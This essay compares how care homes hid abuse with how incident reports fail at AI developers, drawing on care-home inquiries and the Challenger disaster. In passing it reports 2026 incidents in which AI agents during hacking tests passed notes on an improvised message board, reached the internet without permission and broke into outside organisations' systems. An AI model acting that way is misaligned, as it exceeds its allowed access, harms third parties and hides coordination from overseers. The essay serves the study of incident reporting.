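# Abuse concealment in residential care as a model for incident-reporting failures at AI developers

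## Care homes, AI developers and the path of an incident report

Incident reporting means people inside an organisation telling someone with a duty to act that something has gone wrong, or nearly has. For more than half a century, official inquiries into residential care (the homes, hospitals and units where people live and depend on paid staff for their daily needs) have described how staff and managers hid abuse from anyone who would stop it. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now also depend on their own employees to report dangerous events. It is still unclear whether the factors that hid abuse in care homes predict reporting failures at AI developers. Nobody seems to have published the comparison at length, so applying findings from care homes to AI developers is an inference that needs checking.

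Care homes and AI developers are very different, but in both, the people who see an incident first work for the organisation that a report would embarrass. They depend on it for their wages, their references and their standing with colleagues. *AI Companies*, a post by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that presses developers to publish their reporting policies, cites business guidelines saying that employees are often the first to recognise wrongdoing or a risk of harm. AIWI's separate review of whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies found that most people had raised their concern inside the company first, and that reports to outsiders usually followed an internal failure. Whistleblowing here means a worker's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. The review covers only cases that became known, so it can't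 show how often internal reports work or how many people never make one.

### Two organisations and two incidents

*Promoting Rights and Protecting Vulnerabilities and People with Learning Disabilities* (Cambridge, 2012) reprints two papers from 1998 and 1999 on an inquiry into a small group home in South East London. Its two residents both had severe learning disabilities, spoke very little and were sometimes violent. A provider organisation employed the home's care staff and managers, and a public body, the commissioner, paid the provider under a contract. Outside social workers, psychologists and other specialists visited the home, and inspection and audit were supposed to detect poor care.

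The incident came to light when one resident managed to tell her mother that a member of staff had hit her. Her disclosure led to a suspension, a call to the police and, as the investigation went on, the dismissal of other staff for gross misconduct. Further allegations followed of staff kicking residents, prodding them with objects and throwing things at them. Some newer workers told the inquiry that colleagues had encouraged them to hit residents, on the theory that residents would respect them after the first hit. This was institutional abuse, meaning mistreatment that the organisation's own practices cause, permit or hide. Staff had known about it for some time, but the commissioner learned of it through a parent.

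At an AI developer, researchers train the models, safety and security staff test and monitor them, and managers decide whether a training run or a test goes ahead. A board oversees all of these people, often with a safety committee. OpenAI (2026), for example, had its Safety and Security Committee oversee its review of the events described next. A few jurisdictions now require developers to report some incidents to outside regulators.

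OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident at an AI developer involving AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In late May 2026, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents meant to work separately were passing notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should have had no access. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after one of its internal services failed. The leaders handling it did not know that the message board existed or what the contact between agents meant. Hacking tests resumed, and between 11 and 13 July agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests, and it told the public the next day.

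*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an incident as an event that caused harm, or a near miss that could have, and both cases meet that definition. Here the term also covers a serious breach of the organisation's own safety rules, because it would otherwise be easy to argue that the sighting in late May was not an incident. Wei and Heim look for lessons in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, but not residential care, and they leave whistleblowing aside. They focus on how to design a system that receives reports, while the care inquiries mostly address the earlier problem of why people with something to report don't report it.

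### Six steps from event to disclosure

Between an event and the outside world lie six steps, which together make up the reporting chain:

1. Notice: someone sees the event or its traces.
2. Recognise: that person understands that it is an incident and not ordinary work.
3. Tell: the person makes an internal report, an account given to someone inside the organisation who has a duty to act on it.
4. Record: the recipient writes it down where others can find it.
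5. Act: someone with authority investigates, stops the harm or changes the practice.
6. Disclose outside: the organisation gives an account to a regulator, the people affected or the public.

Care guidance already contains a shorter version of this path. The University of Hull's *Early Indicators of Concern*, a guide for people in contact with learning disability services, sets out four steps: record, reflect, talk to someone and act. It draws on cases where nobody acted on the warning signs. Recording comes first in the guide, but the order varies in real cases. At an AI developer, a computer log often holds the record before anyone has noticed anything.

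A chain like this can lose most incidents even when each step usually succeeds. In an invented example, each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the step before it succeeded, so about 26% of incidents get through (0.8 to the sixth power). If staff in the same example become afraid to speak, and "tell" falls to 30% while the other five steps stay at 80%, about 10% get through.

| Incidents still in the chain after each step (invented numbers) | Every step at 80% | "Tell" at 30%, the rest at 80% |
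|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notice | 800 | 800 |
| Recognise | 640 | 640 |
| Tell | 512 | 192 |
| Record | 410 | 154 |
| Act | 328 | 123 |
| Disclose outside | 262 | 98 |

Improving the other steps doesn't make up for a bad one. If the organisation in the right-hand column raised all five of its better steps from 80% to 90%, about 18% of incidents would get out, compared with 26% if it repaired "tell" alone. Even with five perfect steps, it could not pass 30%.

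A regulator sees only the bottom row of the table, so it cannot tell whether 98 disclosures came from 1,000 incidents and a frightened staff or from 375 incidents and a chain that passes on 80% of reports at every step. A low count of disclosed incidents is therefore very weak evidence about safety or reporting, unless there is some other way to find out how many incidents there were.

The model assumes that one person decides whether to report each incident, which is too simple for care homes. If three witnesses each speak up 30% of the time and decide independently, at least one tells in about 66% of cases, and the share of incidents reaching the outside recovers to about 22%. But if witnesses follow one another's example, having three is barely better than having one. Several people saw the abuse in the London home, and for a long time their number made no difference. Fear would probably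 also affect more than one step, since a worker who is afraid to tell a manager may be afraid to write in the daily log too.

### Unrecognised, unspoken or ignored

An incident can stay hidden because nobody recognised it, because someone recognised it and kept quiet, or because someone reported it and nothing happened. These cases look identical from the outside, and people often call all of them "under-reporting".

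Reporting can fail at the "notice" and "recognise" steps without anyone acting in bad faith. *Staff understandings of abuse and poor practice in residential settings* reports interviews with 56 care workers and frontline managers from 14 English services. Each heard the same nine short scenarios, drawn from the real experiences of people with learning disabilities, and had to say whether each one was reasonable practice, poor practice or abuse. They disagreed, although all but one, who had been in the job for a week, had had safeguarding training. When asked beforehand what abuse meant, only three mentioned institutional abuse. The rest thought almost entirely of things that one worker does to one resident. These answers don't show how many real incidents staff miss, but they suggest that training had not given staff a shared understanding of where bad care becomes abuse.

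In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The test machines were meant to be offline but had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither company knew about them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the following day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The transcripts had been there all along and the search took only about a day, so the incidents had gone undetected mainly because nobody had looked for them.

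Silence is a failure of "tell" alone, and it is what most people have in mind when they think of care scandals. One worker told the London inquiry of an instruction to say nothing and a warning about the consequences of reporting. According to Cambridge, some people who did speak had to go on working beside colleagues they had accused or who had threatened them. Such treatment borders on retaliation, the punishment of a worker for reporting, whether by dismissal, isolation or threats. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account mentions an employee who understood what was happening and kept quiet. This is weak evidence that there was no such employee, because a company is unlikely to mention one when describing its own failure, and someone who kept quiet has little reason to say so later.

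A report that reaches the right person can still fail at the "record", "act" or "disclose outside" step. Cambridge mentions the Longcare homes in Buckinghamshire, where social services kept buying places despite allegations of abuse. OpenAI's technical report describes how a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network on 27 June, more than a week before the leaders opened their incident. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and to the agents' message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By 5 July the agents had administrator-level control of the service they were using to communicate.

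That last case is hard to classify. The warning reached people with a duty to act, and they investigated, so they did more than the word "ignored" suggests. They may have failed to recognise how serious it was, which would make this a failure of recognition further up the organisation. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the outcome. It doesn't say whether the team that saw the message board in late May told anyone.

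The distinction matters because these failures need largely different remedies. A confidential hotline would not have helped with Anthropic's three incidents, because no one had anything to report. Better log monitoring does not help a new care worker who has seen abuse but is afraid of a colleague. Where managers receive reports and do not act on them, encouraging more reports mostly teaches staff that reporting is pointless. Those reports need to go to someone independent who has the power to stop the reported conduct.

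### What the comparison has to show

Research on care homes describes four mechanisms that might also operate at AI developers. The first is deviant norms, where the group treats as normal what outsiders would condemn, so staff see nothing to report. The second is mutual surveillance, where staff watch one another and inform on colleagues to those who hold power in the group, so anyone thinking of reporting expects to be found out. The third is weak supervision, where managers are absent too much, or are too anxious to avoid confrontation, to see what is going on or deal with it. The fourth is inexperienced hiring, which fills posts with people who have nothing to compare the group's practices with and little standing to object.

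These parallels can explain failures at an AI developer only if the cause is the same in both settings. Both settings are closed to outsiders, but for different reasons. The London home was isolated because the provider's managers kept away and the staff resisted visiting professionals. An AI developer restricts access in part to protect its models from theft, which is itself a safety measure. Treating the two as equivalent would overlook the risk of theft that comes with opening up an AI developer, which did not arise at the home.

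The comparison also has to make predictions that could turn out false, and they must be more specific than that some incidents will go unreported, which is true of every large organisation. Each of the four mechanisms allows such a prediction. If deviant norms suppress reporting, newcomers and outside reviewers should object to practices that long-serving staff no longer remark on. If mutual surveillance does, people should report much more through a channel their colleagues cannot see. If weak supervision is a cause, teams whose managers are rarely present should report less than others whose work is equally risky. If inexperience is a cause, recruits who have worked in aviation or nuclear safety should raise concerns sooner than those who come straight from university.

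A sighting in late May had not reached the responsible leaders by July. This fits weak supervision, but it fits equally well with ordinary confusion in a busy company where nobody had settled when a strange observation becomes an emergency. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. If confusion was the cause, these rules should fix most of the problem. The care model predicts that they will change little by themselves. In the London home, staff had guidelines for supporting both residents, but one worker told the inquiry that there would be "Hell to pay" for following them.

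## Theories of why care institutions hide abuse

### From bad apples to the organisation

*Towards an explanation of the corruption of care* (Wardhaugh and Wilding, 1993) reports that investigators of abuse scandals in Britain's long-stay hospitals in the late 1960s and 1970s first assumed that a few "bad apples" had corrupted a ward. Their findings soon forced them to examine how the hospital itself worked.

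Goffman's *Asylums* (1961) defines a total institution as a place where many people in a similar situation live and work together under formal administration, cut off from wider society. They sleep, work and play in one place, under one authority and on one timetable, among a crowd whom the staff treat alike, whereas most people do these things in different places and under different authorities. Goffman's examples include old people's homes, prisons, ships and monasteries. In each, a small staff supervises a large group, and each side tends to see the other through hostile stereotypes. On this view, the arrangement itself causes much of the harm, regardless of which staff are on duty.

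Goffman's *Asylums* explains abuse better than it explains why staff keep silent about it, because the book is mainly about the inmates. In its account, staff often work an eight-hour day and belong to the outside world. They could tell a friend or relative what they had seen on any evening, and Goffman's definition of a total institution doesn't explain why they wouldn't.

J. P. Martin's *Hospitals in Trouble* (1984) is a study of the hospital inquiries. Its main findings, according to Peter Kennedy's review, *Hospitals in Trouble by J. P. Martin*, are that professional isolation repeatedly led to poor standards, that staff put loyalty to colleagues before the welfare of patients, and that the whistleblower was often a newcomer. Complainants and witnesses faced ostracism and worse, even after hospitals had greatly improved their complaints procedures. Martin also casts doubt on the simplest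 organisational explanation, that wards had too few nurses, because incidents continued even as nursing numbers rose two and a half times between 1969 and 1981. Kennedy adds that a low ratio of nurses to patients was still one of the better predictors of trouble, so staffing probably mattered but was not a sufficient explanation.

The "bad apples" explanation has not disappeared entirely. *Missing years of abuse in children's homes* (Stein, 2006) begins with abusers who targeted vulnerable children for their own purposes, and only then asks why nobody stopped them. A badly run home may attract such people as well as corrupt ordinary workers, and better vetting helps only with the first problem. The distinction matters less for theories of silence, which must still explain why colleagues who knew said nothing, whether the abuser arrived corrupt or became so.

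### Eight propositions about corrupted care

Wardhaugh and Wilding use "corruption of care" to mean a caring organisation's active betrayal of the values it is meant to serve. They follow the psychologist Herbert Kelman in asking what weakens people's normal inhibitions against violence, more than what makes people want to be violent, and they propose eight conditions that weaken those inhibitions. Because they treat silence as one of the causes of abuse and don't separate the two, the sorting in this table is an interpretation.

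| Condition linked to the corruption of care | Bearing on abuse | Bearing on silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal moral concerns are neutralised | Strong: staff stop seeing residents as fully human | Some: mistreatment no longer looks like an incident |
| 2. Staff hold power over residents and have little elsewhere | Strong | Some: staff whom nobody consults expect little from reporting |
| 3. The work is pressured and undervalued | Strong: control becomes the main aim | Some: managers ask few questions while order lasts |
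| 4. Management fails | Strong | Strong: managers reject or ignore complaints |
| 5. The organisation is enclosed and inward-looking | Some | Strong |
| 6. Nobody is clearly accountable | Some | Strong: no one has to ask, or answer |
| 7. Work follows certain models: professional autonomy, hierarchy, large size, grouping the hardest cases together, bureaucracy | Strong | Strong: complaints must climb a long ladder |
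| 8. Residents belong to groups that society values little | Strong | Some: few people believe them, and relatives seldom visit |

The distinction between explaining abuse and explaining silence about it matters for any comparison with AI developers. A theory that attributes abuse to staff despising the people in their care explains little about a company with no residents. A theory of silence can still apply there, because it requires only workers, managers and something they have reason to hide.

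Three of the propositions concern how staff see residents. Admission routines that take away people's clothes and belongings make them seem less than the people they were, and staff who believe that residents "don't understand" find rough treatment easier to excuse. Hard work with poor resources then pushes everyone towards keeping order, and when order is kept, managers rarely ask how staff achieved it.

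Care workers have nearly absolute control over residents, down to who may use the bathroom and when. Yet their employers take them for granted, give them little support and don't consult them about their own work. Wardhaugh and Wilding suspect that this combination of power and powerlessness is dangerous because people who are denied full moral standing may stop behaving in a fully moral way towards others. They warn against inferring a simple cause, since the evidence they cite shows only a correlation between staff involvement and good care. Powerlessness may also discourage reporting, because a worker who has never managed to change a rota has little reason to think that a report of abuse will change anything.

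"Towards an Explanation of the Corruption of Care" concedes that blaming management is close to a truism, because corrupted care is itself a failure of management, but it also gives reasons why managers failed. Some middle managers belonged to the same social circle as the ward staff and risked losing it if they fell out with them. Others ignored problems as long as the place ran smoothly, or deferred to doctors in the name of clinical autonomy. At Farleigh Hospital, the deputy medical superintendent admitted to the inquiry that he did not know how the patients on one ward spent their day, and had not asked because he regarded it as a nursing matter. A nurse on that ward could hardly have reported a concern about it to him.

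Wardhaugh and Wilding give four links between an enclosed organisation and corrupted care:

1. A close-knit group can easily stifle complaints. The people whose complaints led to the hospital inquiries were almost always outsiders of some kind, such as students and new or junior staff. At Farleigh, ward staff laughed at them.
2. Criticism costs insiders a great deal. Staff in these hospitals worked and spent their leisure with the same people, so anyone who broke ranks faced isolation in both. (Goffman's staff, who go home to a different world, would have had less to lose.)
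3. New ideas don't arrive, and the organisation comes to judge itself by its own standards. A worker with doubts has no outside notion of good practice to appeal to.
4. Practice settles into routine with low aims, mainly control and the absence of trouble. From there to abuse is a short step, so people hardly notice taking it. Where staff expect more of themselves, they are more likely to see the slide.

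These links damage different steps of the reporting chain. Stifled complaints are a failure to act, because somebody has already told. The consequences of breaking ranks stop people telling, while inward-looking standards and low aims stop them recognising that anything is wrong. Isolation can therefore weaken three steps at once. If it cut "recognise", "tell" and "act" to 50% each in the earlier invented chain, the share of incidents getting out would fall from about 26% to about 6%.

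The paper calls its analysis "preliminary" and "provocative", and says that its propositions don't all apply in every situation. It uses a single case as its example throughout: pindown, a regime of isolation and punishment in English children's homes.

### When a fix moves the harm

In *Wicked problems or wicked people?*, Burns, Hyde and Killett (2013) doubt that it works to answer a list of conditions with a list of remedies, such as training staff, strengthening managers and writing better records. They borrow the distinction between tame and wicked problems from the planning theorists Rittel and Webber. A tame problem has a clear definition, and people can tell when they have solved it. A wicked problem has no agreed definition or stopping point, and each attempted solution tends to produce another problem.

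Researchers studied eight English care homes for older people, three with a history of poor inspection reports and five with a history of good ones. They observed daily life for 294 hours and interviewed 86 staff and 38 residents. At one home, given the pseudonym Honeysuckle Place, managers had replaced rigid mealtimes with a restaurant-style service. The residents liked the food, but the dining room was downstairs, while all 20 bedrooms and the nearest toilets were upstairs, and residents had to share one small lift. Meals now took longer, the kitchen staff needed the room empty before they could clean it, and some residents soiled themselves while waiting their turn. The manager then encouraged staff to sit and have tea with residents after the meal, which made the rush to the toilets worse.

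Another of their homes, The Laurels, is more relevant to reporting. A family there complained about a resident's care, and staff came to regard them as too demanding. The home moved the resident to a room near the manager's office, where care was better. In more distant parts of the building, residents with no one to speak for them went unwashed, and some staff shouted at them for ringing the bell. Because the family's complaint had been resolved and the residents still being harmed couldn't complain, anyone who judged the home by its complaints would have seen an improvement.

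At Ash Court, staff kept a record of how often residents rang for help. One woman, upset at being refused help to go to bed, asked to see the senior worker on duty. He told her off and cited the record as proof that she rang too much. Good record-keeping did not protect her, because the people who held the record used it against her.

An AI developer could displace a reporting problem in much the same way. If it opened a confidential hotline and the number of reports tripled, but the same two people investigated them all, the failure would move from "tell" to "act".

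Calling a problem wicked can also become an excuse for not fixing it. Burns and colleagues accept that some problems in care have easy solutions. A toilet beside the dining room would probably have solved most of the trouble at Honeysuckle Place. The residents and junior staff understood what was going wrong, but they had little say in how the manager defined the problem.

### Normal deviance and shared silence

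Two theories from outside care describe the "recognise" and "tell" failures more precisely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the first by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of a booster rocket. A presidential commission described NASA managers as having knowingly taken a chance and broken rules to keep to a schedule.

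In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) says she started from the same view and abandoned it. She closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. For instance, the commissioners had been angry that a manager kept "waiving" a launch constraint, which they took to mean ignoring it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed and recorded exception, granted after an extra engineering review.

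Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated from launch to launch. Engineers saw damage to the O-rings after a flight and officially treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return became a precedent for accepting the same damage or slightly worse. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance and gives three causes. Managers and engineers came to share a belief, through repeated decisions, that the damage was acceptable. Tight budgets, a crowded schedule and ordinary engineering habits made trade-offs between safety and cost seem routine. The organisation's structure also hid how serious the problem was, although everybody knew about the damage. Engineers at the lowest level of pre-launch review argued all day over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the charts had been cut to two pages and the discussion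 to ten minutes.

NASA had plenty of reports and records, but its people still failed to recognise what they were looking at. Hospital staff who hit patients out of sight of visitors, by contrast, were presumably hiding something. Some care scandals do resemble Vaughan's case, though. In what Stein calls sanctioned abuse, staff at certain children's homes ran abusive regimes openly and recorded them as treatment. When children at one home complained, senior managers treated the complaints as misunderstandings of the therapy or symptoms of the children's disturbance, and so could only see a complaint as confirming that the child needed more treatment.

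Normalisation also changes what an objector has to prove. Engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's final launch, but after years of flights with damaged seals, they had to show that this one was different. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe.

Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly, read Vaughan's manuscript and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint has some force, because seven of the 15 working engineers in the discussion on the eve of the launch opposed going ahead. They had much the same training and history as those in favour, so a shared culture can't fully explain who speaks up.

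The second theory concerns people who do recognise a problem. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* tries to explain why most of a workforce stays quiet, not just one timid employee. In their account, managers fear bad news, particularly from subordinates. Managers often also believe, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that the people at the top know best and that agreement is a sign of health. They therefore keep decisions to themselves, give employees few ways to raise their views and show annoyance at bad news. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both, and managers mistake their silence for agreement.

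Staff can become afraid to speak up even when no one has been punished. In Morrison and Milliken's example, someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two, perhaps wrongly, and the story spreads. A manager who has never retaliated against anyone may still run a frightened team, and may not know it.

This evidence on employee silence comes from ordinary workplaces. In a survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Of the working MBA students whom Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85% had felt unable to raise a concern. In a later study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found that people most often kept quiet because they feared being labelled negatively and damaging their relationships as a result. NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor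 Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* reports that most of the 40 employees, all at knowledge companies, had kept concerns from their supervisors. Their third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

These findings make silence at AI developers more likely, but they also make the care-home comparison less necessary. If office workers with marketable skills keep quiet about workflow and ethics, a researcher might do the same without the conditions of a locked ward. The care model is useful only if it predicts something beyond this ordinary reticence.

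### Four routes to a missing report

**Deviant norms.** Each time a group repeats a risky practice without harm, its members accept the next repetition more easily, until even an incident seems normal to them. Reporting then fails at the "recognise" step.

At an AI developer, early objections should come disproportionately from newcomers and outside reviewers, and newcomers should object less as they settle in. But Vaughan found that NASA kept making the same decisions about the O-rings even as its personnel changed, because the new people had the same engineering outlook as the old. Researchers who move from one AI developer to another may similarly bring the industry's norms with them, so recruits from outside the industry should object more than recruits from rivals. If both groups object equally often, the norms are probably specific to that company. Newcomers also complain about things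 they have misunderstood, so it would help to know how many of their complaints an independent reviewer upholds.

**Mutual surveillance.** Staff depend on one another for help and company, so the group's informal leaders can isolate or threaten anyone whom colleagues inform on. Witnesses therefore keep what they know to themselves, and reporting fails at "tell". Wardhaugh and Wilding describe the solidarity and ostracism, but the account of staff informing on one another comes mainly from case studies such as Cambridge's.

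If a reporting channel hidden from colleagues brings in more reports, the increase should be largest in close-knit teams, and larger for reports about people than for reports about faulty equipment. This pattern would distinguish fear of colleagues from the sense of futility that Morrison and Milliken describe. Secrecy does little for people who think reporting is pointless, and seeing managers act on an earlier report should encourage them more.

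In the **weak supervision** theory, absent or timid managers don't welcome the few reports they receive, so they write nothing down and change nothing. Staff notice this, and later witnesses don't report what they see. The process fails first at the "record" and "act" steps, and then at "tell".

If this mechanism operates at an AI developer, unanswered reports in poorly supervised teams should pile up before the number of new reports falls. Fear or deviant norms would better explain a team that never reported anything. Reporting should also recover when an attentive manager takes over, even if the rest of the team stays the same.

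**Inexperienced hiring.** Untrained recruits copy existing staff and assume that what they see is the job. This breaks "recognise". It also breaks "tell", though to a lesser extent, because recruits who do have doubts lack the standing to press them.

The theorists give this mechanism the least support. Wardhaugh and Wilding say that the staff with the hardest jobs are the least trained and are often out of their depth. But they also say, as Martin does, that students and new staff made many of the complaints. Both can be true only if being new to the group differs from being new to the work. A student nurse who is new to the ward has recently learned how nursing should be done, unlike an untrained care assistant.

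A fair test at an AI developer would compare how often recruits from aviation or nuclear safety and new graduates hired at the same time report incidents in their first months. If the graduates report just as much, inexperience isn't what keeps people quiet, and newcomers of any kind may be an asset.

### Scandals without a comparison group

Most of the theory about care rests on homes and hospitals that had already become notorious. Inquiries into them can show how many were enclosed, but not whether scandal is more common in enclosed institutions, because that also depends on how many institutions without a scandal were enclosed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 institutions with a scandal were enclosed. If 810 of another 900 institutions with no scandal were enclosed too, the rate of scandal is 10% in both enclosed and open institutions. If only 270 of the 900 were enclosed,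 the rate is 25% in enclosed institutions and under 2% in open ones.

Some evidence suggests that the missing figures would matter. Kennedy, a psychiatrist writing in the 1980s, knew of wards where discouraged staff did an inadequate best and no incidents had yet occurred. Kennedy also mentions incidents in forgotten corners of the service, sometimes close to clinical units of the highest standard, so hospital-wide conditions can't fully explain what happens on one ward. The number of known scandals also depends on who investigates. Martin speculated that several investigations that became major public inquiries in England would have led to no published report in Scotland, where the commission responsible worked more discreetly. Stein notes that central government collected no information on abuse in British children's homes between the mid-1960s and mid-1980s.

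Vaughan found the same error in the Challenger investigation. The commissioners were shocked to find the phrase "acceptable risk" in the engineering charts for the boosters, but they had not checked the charts for other parts of the shuttle, where she found it too. NASA's engineers had accepted known risks in many parts that did not destroy a spacecraft, so accepting a risk by the official procedure can't be enough to predict a disaster. In her 1996 book, she warned that the causes of the accident lay in NASA's organisation and were returning, and in 2003 the agency lost the shuttle Columbia. That prediction is better evidence for her theory than explaining another scandal afterwards would be, although an experimental spacecraft was fairly likely to have another accident anyway.

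Burns and colleagues come closest to comparing good homes with poor ones, since most of the homes they studied had good inspection records. But they used the homes to follow how harm arises, and did not test whether any condition was more common in the poor ones. Even with such a test, it would be hard to refute the eight propositions of Wardhaugh and Wilding, who hold pindown's managers culpable whether or not they knew about the regime. That is reasonable as a moral judgement, but as an explanation it leaves few cases that could count against it.

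A further difficulty is that every known scandal is one where silence eventually failed. If an experienced nurse reports a colleague early and the matron dismisses the colleague, there is no inquiry and no published account. Insider complaints that worked are therefore missing from the record, and that alone could make outsiders look like the only people who speak up. The first of the four predictions is especially vulnerable to this bias. Counting the whistleblowers in public controversies about AI would repeat the mistake, so a fair test needs a developer's own log of internal reports, including those that managers settled quietly within a week.

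## What inquiries into care homes found

Inquiry reports are the main published evidence on how abuse stays hidden in care. Each examines one place or organisation in detail, often using files that researchers could not access, and can show how far a warning got and who stopped it. In the four English cases described here, warnings stopped at different steps of the reporting chain. Staff fear was clearly the main obstacle in only one, the group home in South East London.

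### The group home in London

*The First Hit* (Cambridge, 1999) gives the fullest account of that home, which comes closer than the other cases to showing all four mechanisms together. The commissioner set up the inquiry after the service collapsed. The panel, which included managers from the local agencies that bought services, read policies, audits, accident data and the residents' records. It also interviewed staff, managers, visiting specialists and witnesses to the alleged assaults. The panel looked for barriers to disclosure at four levels so that it would not examine only the people accused of hitting residents.

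| Level | What the panel examined | Barriers to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The two residents and their dealings with staff | Both had great difficulty communicating, and probably in understanding that what happened to them was a crime |
| House | The staff team, its supervision, shifts and records | Threats within the team, weak managers, resistance to outside training |
| Professional | Social work, psychology, psychiatry and other specialist help | No training in recognising abuse, and no shared view of what was wrong |
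| Organisational | Contracts, audits and policies across agencies | Contracts didn't require skill in protecting adults from abuse, and audits didn't ask about it |

The home was isolated even though it stood in an ordinary residential street. Staff arranged their shifts to work at quiet times or with particular colleagues. Training sessions and specialists' appointments, which would have brought outsiders in, kept falling through. The manager tended to give way when staff challenged him. Nobody disciplined the main alleged abuser for repeated absences or for refusing to work with outside professionals.

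Staff also refused to keep records that specialists needed. The specialists had designed programmes to reduce residents' violent behaviour, and these depended on staff noting what happened before and after each outburst. When one resident's outbursts became more frequent and severe, the specialists had no data to explain why. Cambridge says that professionals in this position are tempted to look at visible factors, such as medication, and not at hidden ones, such as assault. The missing records therefore hid the abuse without anyone having to lie. Missing or unread logs could also hide incidents at an AI developer, even if nobody intended it.

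The paper's title comes from how the team drew in new staff. Recruits with little training faced situations in which they were likely to fail. The principal alleged abuser then challenged their abilities and undermined them, and a core group of colleagues joined in. The recruits were then advised to hit a resident once. Managers did not support anyone who doubted this, and newcomers soon lost the confidence to object.

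A recruit who took the advice had committed an assault and could hardly report the others without admitting it. This is an inference, though one witness said something similar, that everyone was guilty of not following policies because they did not know what else to do. If taking part keeps people quiet, employees of an AI developer who have bent a safety rule themselves are likely to report breaches of it less often than colleagues who have only watched.

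Staff who gave evidence after the resident's disclosure to her mother had to work beside people they had accused. Some had to repay money they owed from stress-related sick leave, and others heard little about how the case was going. Local whistleblowing procedures were at an early stage and didn't say how to protect a witness. Some of this looks like ordinary payroll administration, and Cambridge doesn't claim that anyone meant it as punishment, but low-paid colleagues deciding whether to come forward might have seen it that way.

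Isolation, timid managers, untrained recruits and threats were all present in this home, so this case alone can't establish which did the most harm. The team also had one dominant member. Removing that person might have restored reporting without any other reform, or the core group might have carried on as before. The commissioner ended the provider's contract and brought in another organisation, so nobody learned which would have happened.

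### Pindown and the log books

Pindown, the regime that Wardhaugh and Wilding took as their example, involved very little secrecy. Between 1983 and 1989, staff in Staffordshire children's homes used it on at least 132 children aged nine and over to punish running away, truancy, theft or bullying. They took away the children's clothes and shoes and kept them alone in barely furnished rooms, in one case for 84 days in a row. One home's written rules required children to eat in their bedrooms, to knock and wait if they wanted a drink or the bathroom, and not to speak to one another. The homes' log books recorded the treatment as "loss of privileges".

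Several steps of the chain therefore worked, at least formally, because staff knew what they were doing and wrote it down where their managers could find it. But it was not recognised as abuse. The wording contributed to this, because a manager who reads that a child has lost some privileges has little reason to ask more. Managers were also not looking for problems. The department had to find £1.5 million in cuts, and a log book at one home with 15 places recorded 30 children playing football there. The director of social services later described a clear decision not to interfere with the social worker in charge as long as he "produced the goods".

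Many people outside the homes dealt with these children. Social workers could visit by arrangement with the team leader, and the police knew the homes well because so many children ran away. The barrister Allan Levy chaired the inquiry with Barbara Kahan. It concluded in 1991 that the police, teachers, the probation service and the government's Social Services Inspectorate had all failed the children. None of them had stopped the regime, which lasted about six years.

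On 2 October 1989 a solicitor phoned the deputy director about a 15-year-old client who had broken her ankle trying to escape from one of the homes. The director ordered an end to pindown there the next day, so the council had evidently already had the power to stop it.

Pindown suggests a limit to the prediction that outsiders will object to deviant norms. The police, teachers and inspectors were also outsiders, but they had to keep working with the people who ran the home, while the solicitor's job was to represent the girl against them. An outside reviewer whom an AI developer chooses, pays and schedules is probably more like the social worker who visited by arrangement.

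### Lambeth and the handling of complaints

The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, a national inquiry for England and Wales, reported in 2021 on five children's homes run by the London borough of Lambeth. By 2020 the council knew of 705 former residents of three of the homes who had complained of sexual abuse. Many of them complained only as adults, so the total doesn't show how many told someone at the time. The council could identify only one senior employee it had disciplined in connection with the abuse over some 40 years. In 1977 a boy died at Shirley Oaks, the largest of the homes. He had accused his house father of abusing him, but the council did not tell the coroner, so the information stopped at the last step, disclosure to an outside body.

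The Abuse in Care Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Conclusion on the care settings and people responsible for care* describes how managers in New Zealand kept reports of abuse within their institutions between 1950 and 1999. They treated abuse as an employment matter or, in religious institutions, as a sin to forgive. They called complainants liars, moved the accused to other institutions and signed confidential settlements, and some wrote good references that helped abusers get new jobs in care. Some government agencies ran homes, set the standards for them and monitored compliance, so a manager who confirmed a complaint also confirmed that the agency's own oversight had failed.

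### Winterbourne View

Flynn (2012), in *Winterbourne View Hospital*, reviews a case in which almost everyone who could have acted on a warning received it. Winterbourne View was a private hospital near Bristol with 24 beds for adults with learning disabilities and autism, most of them detained under mental health law. Its owner, Castlebeck, charged an average of £3,500 a week for each patient, and the hospital turned over £3.7 million in 2010, so lack of money doesn't explain what happened. Most of the staff were support workers, who had no code of conduct or minimum standard of training.

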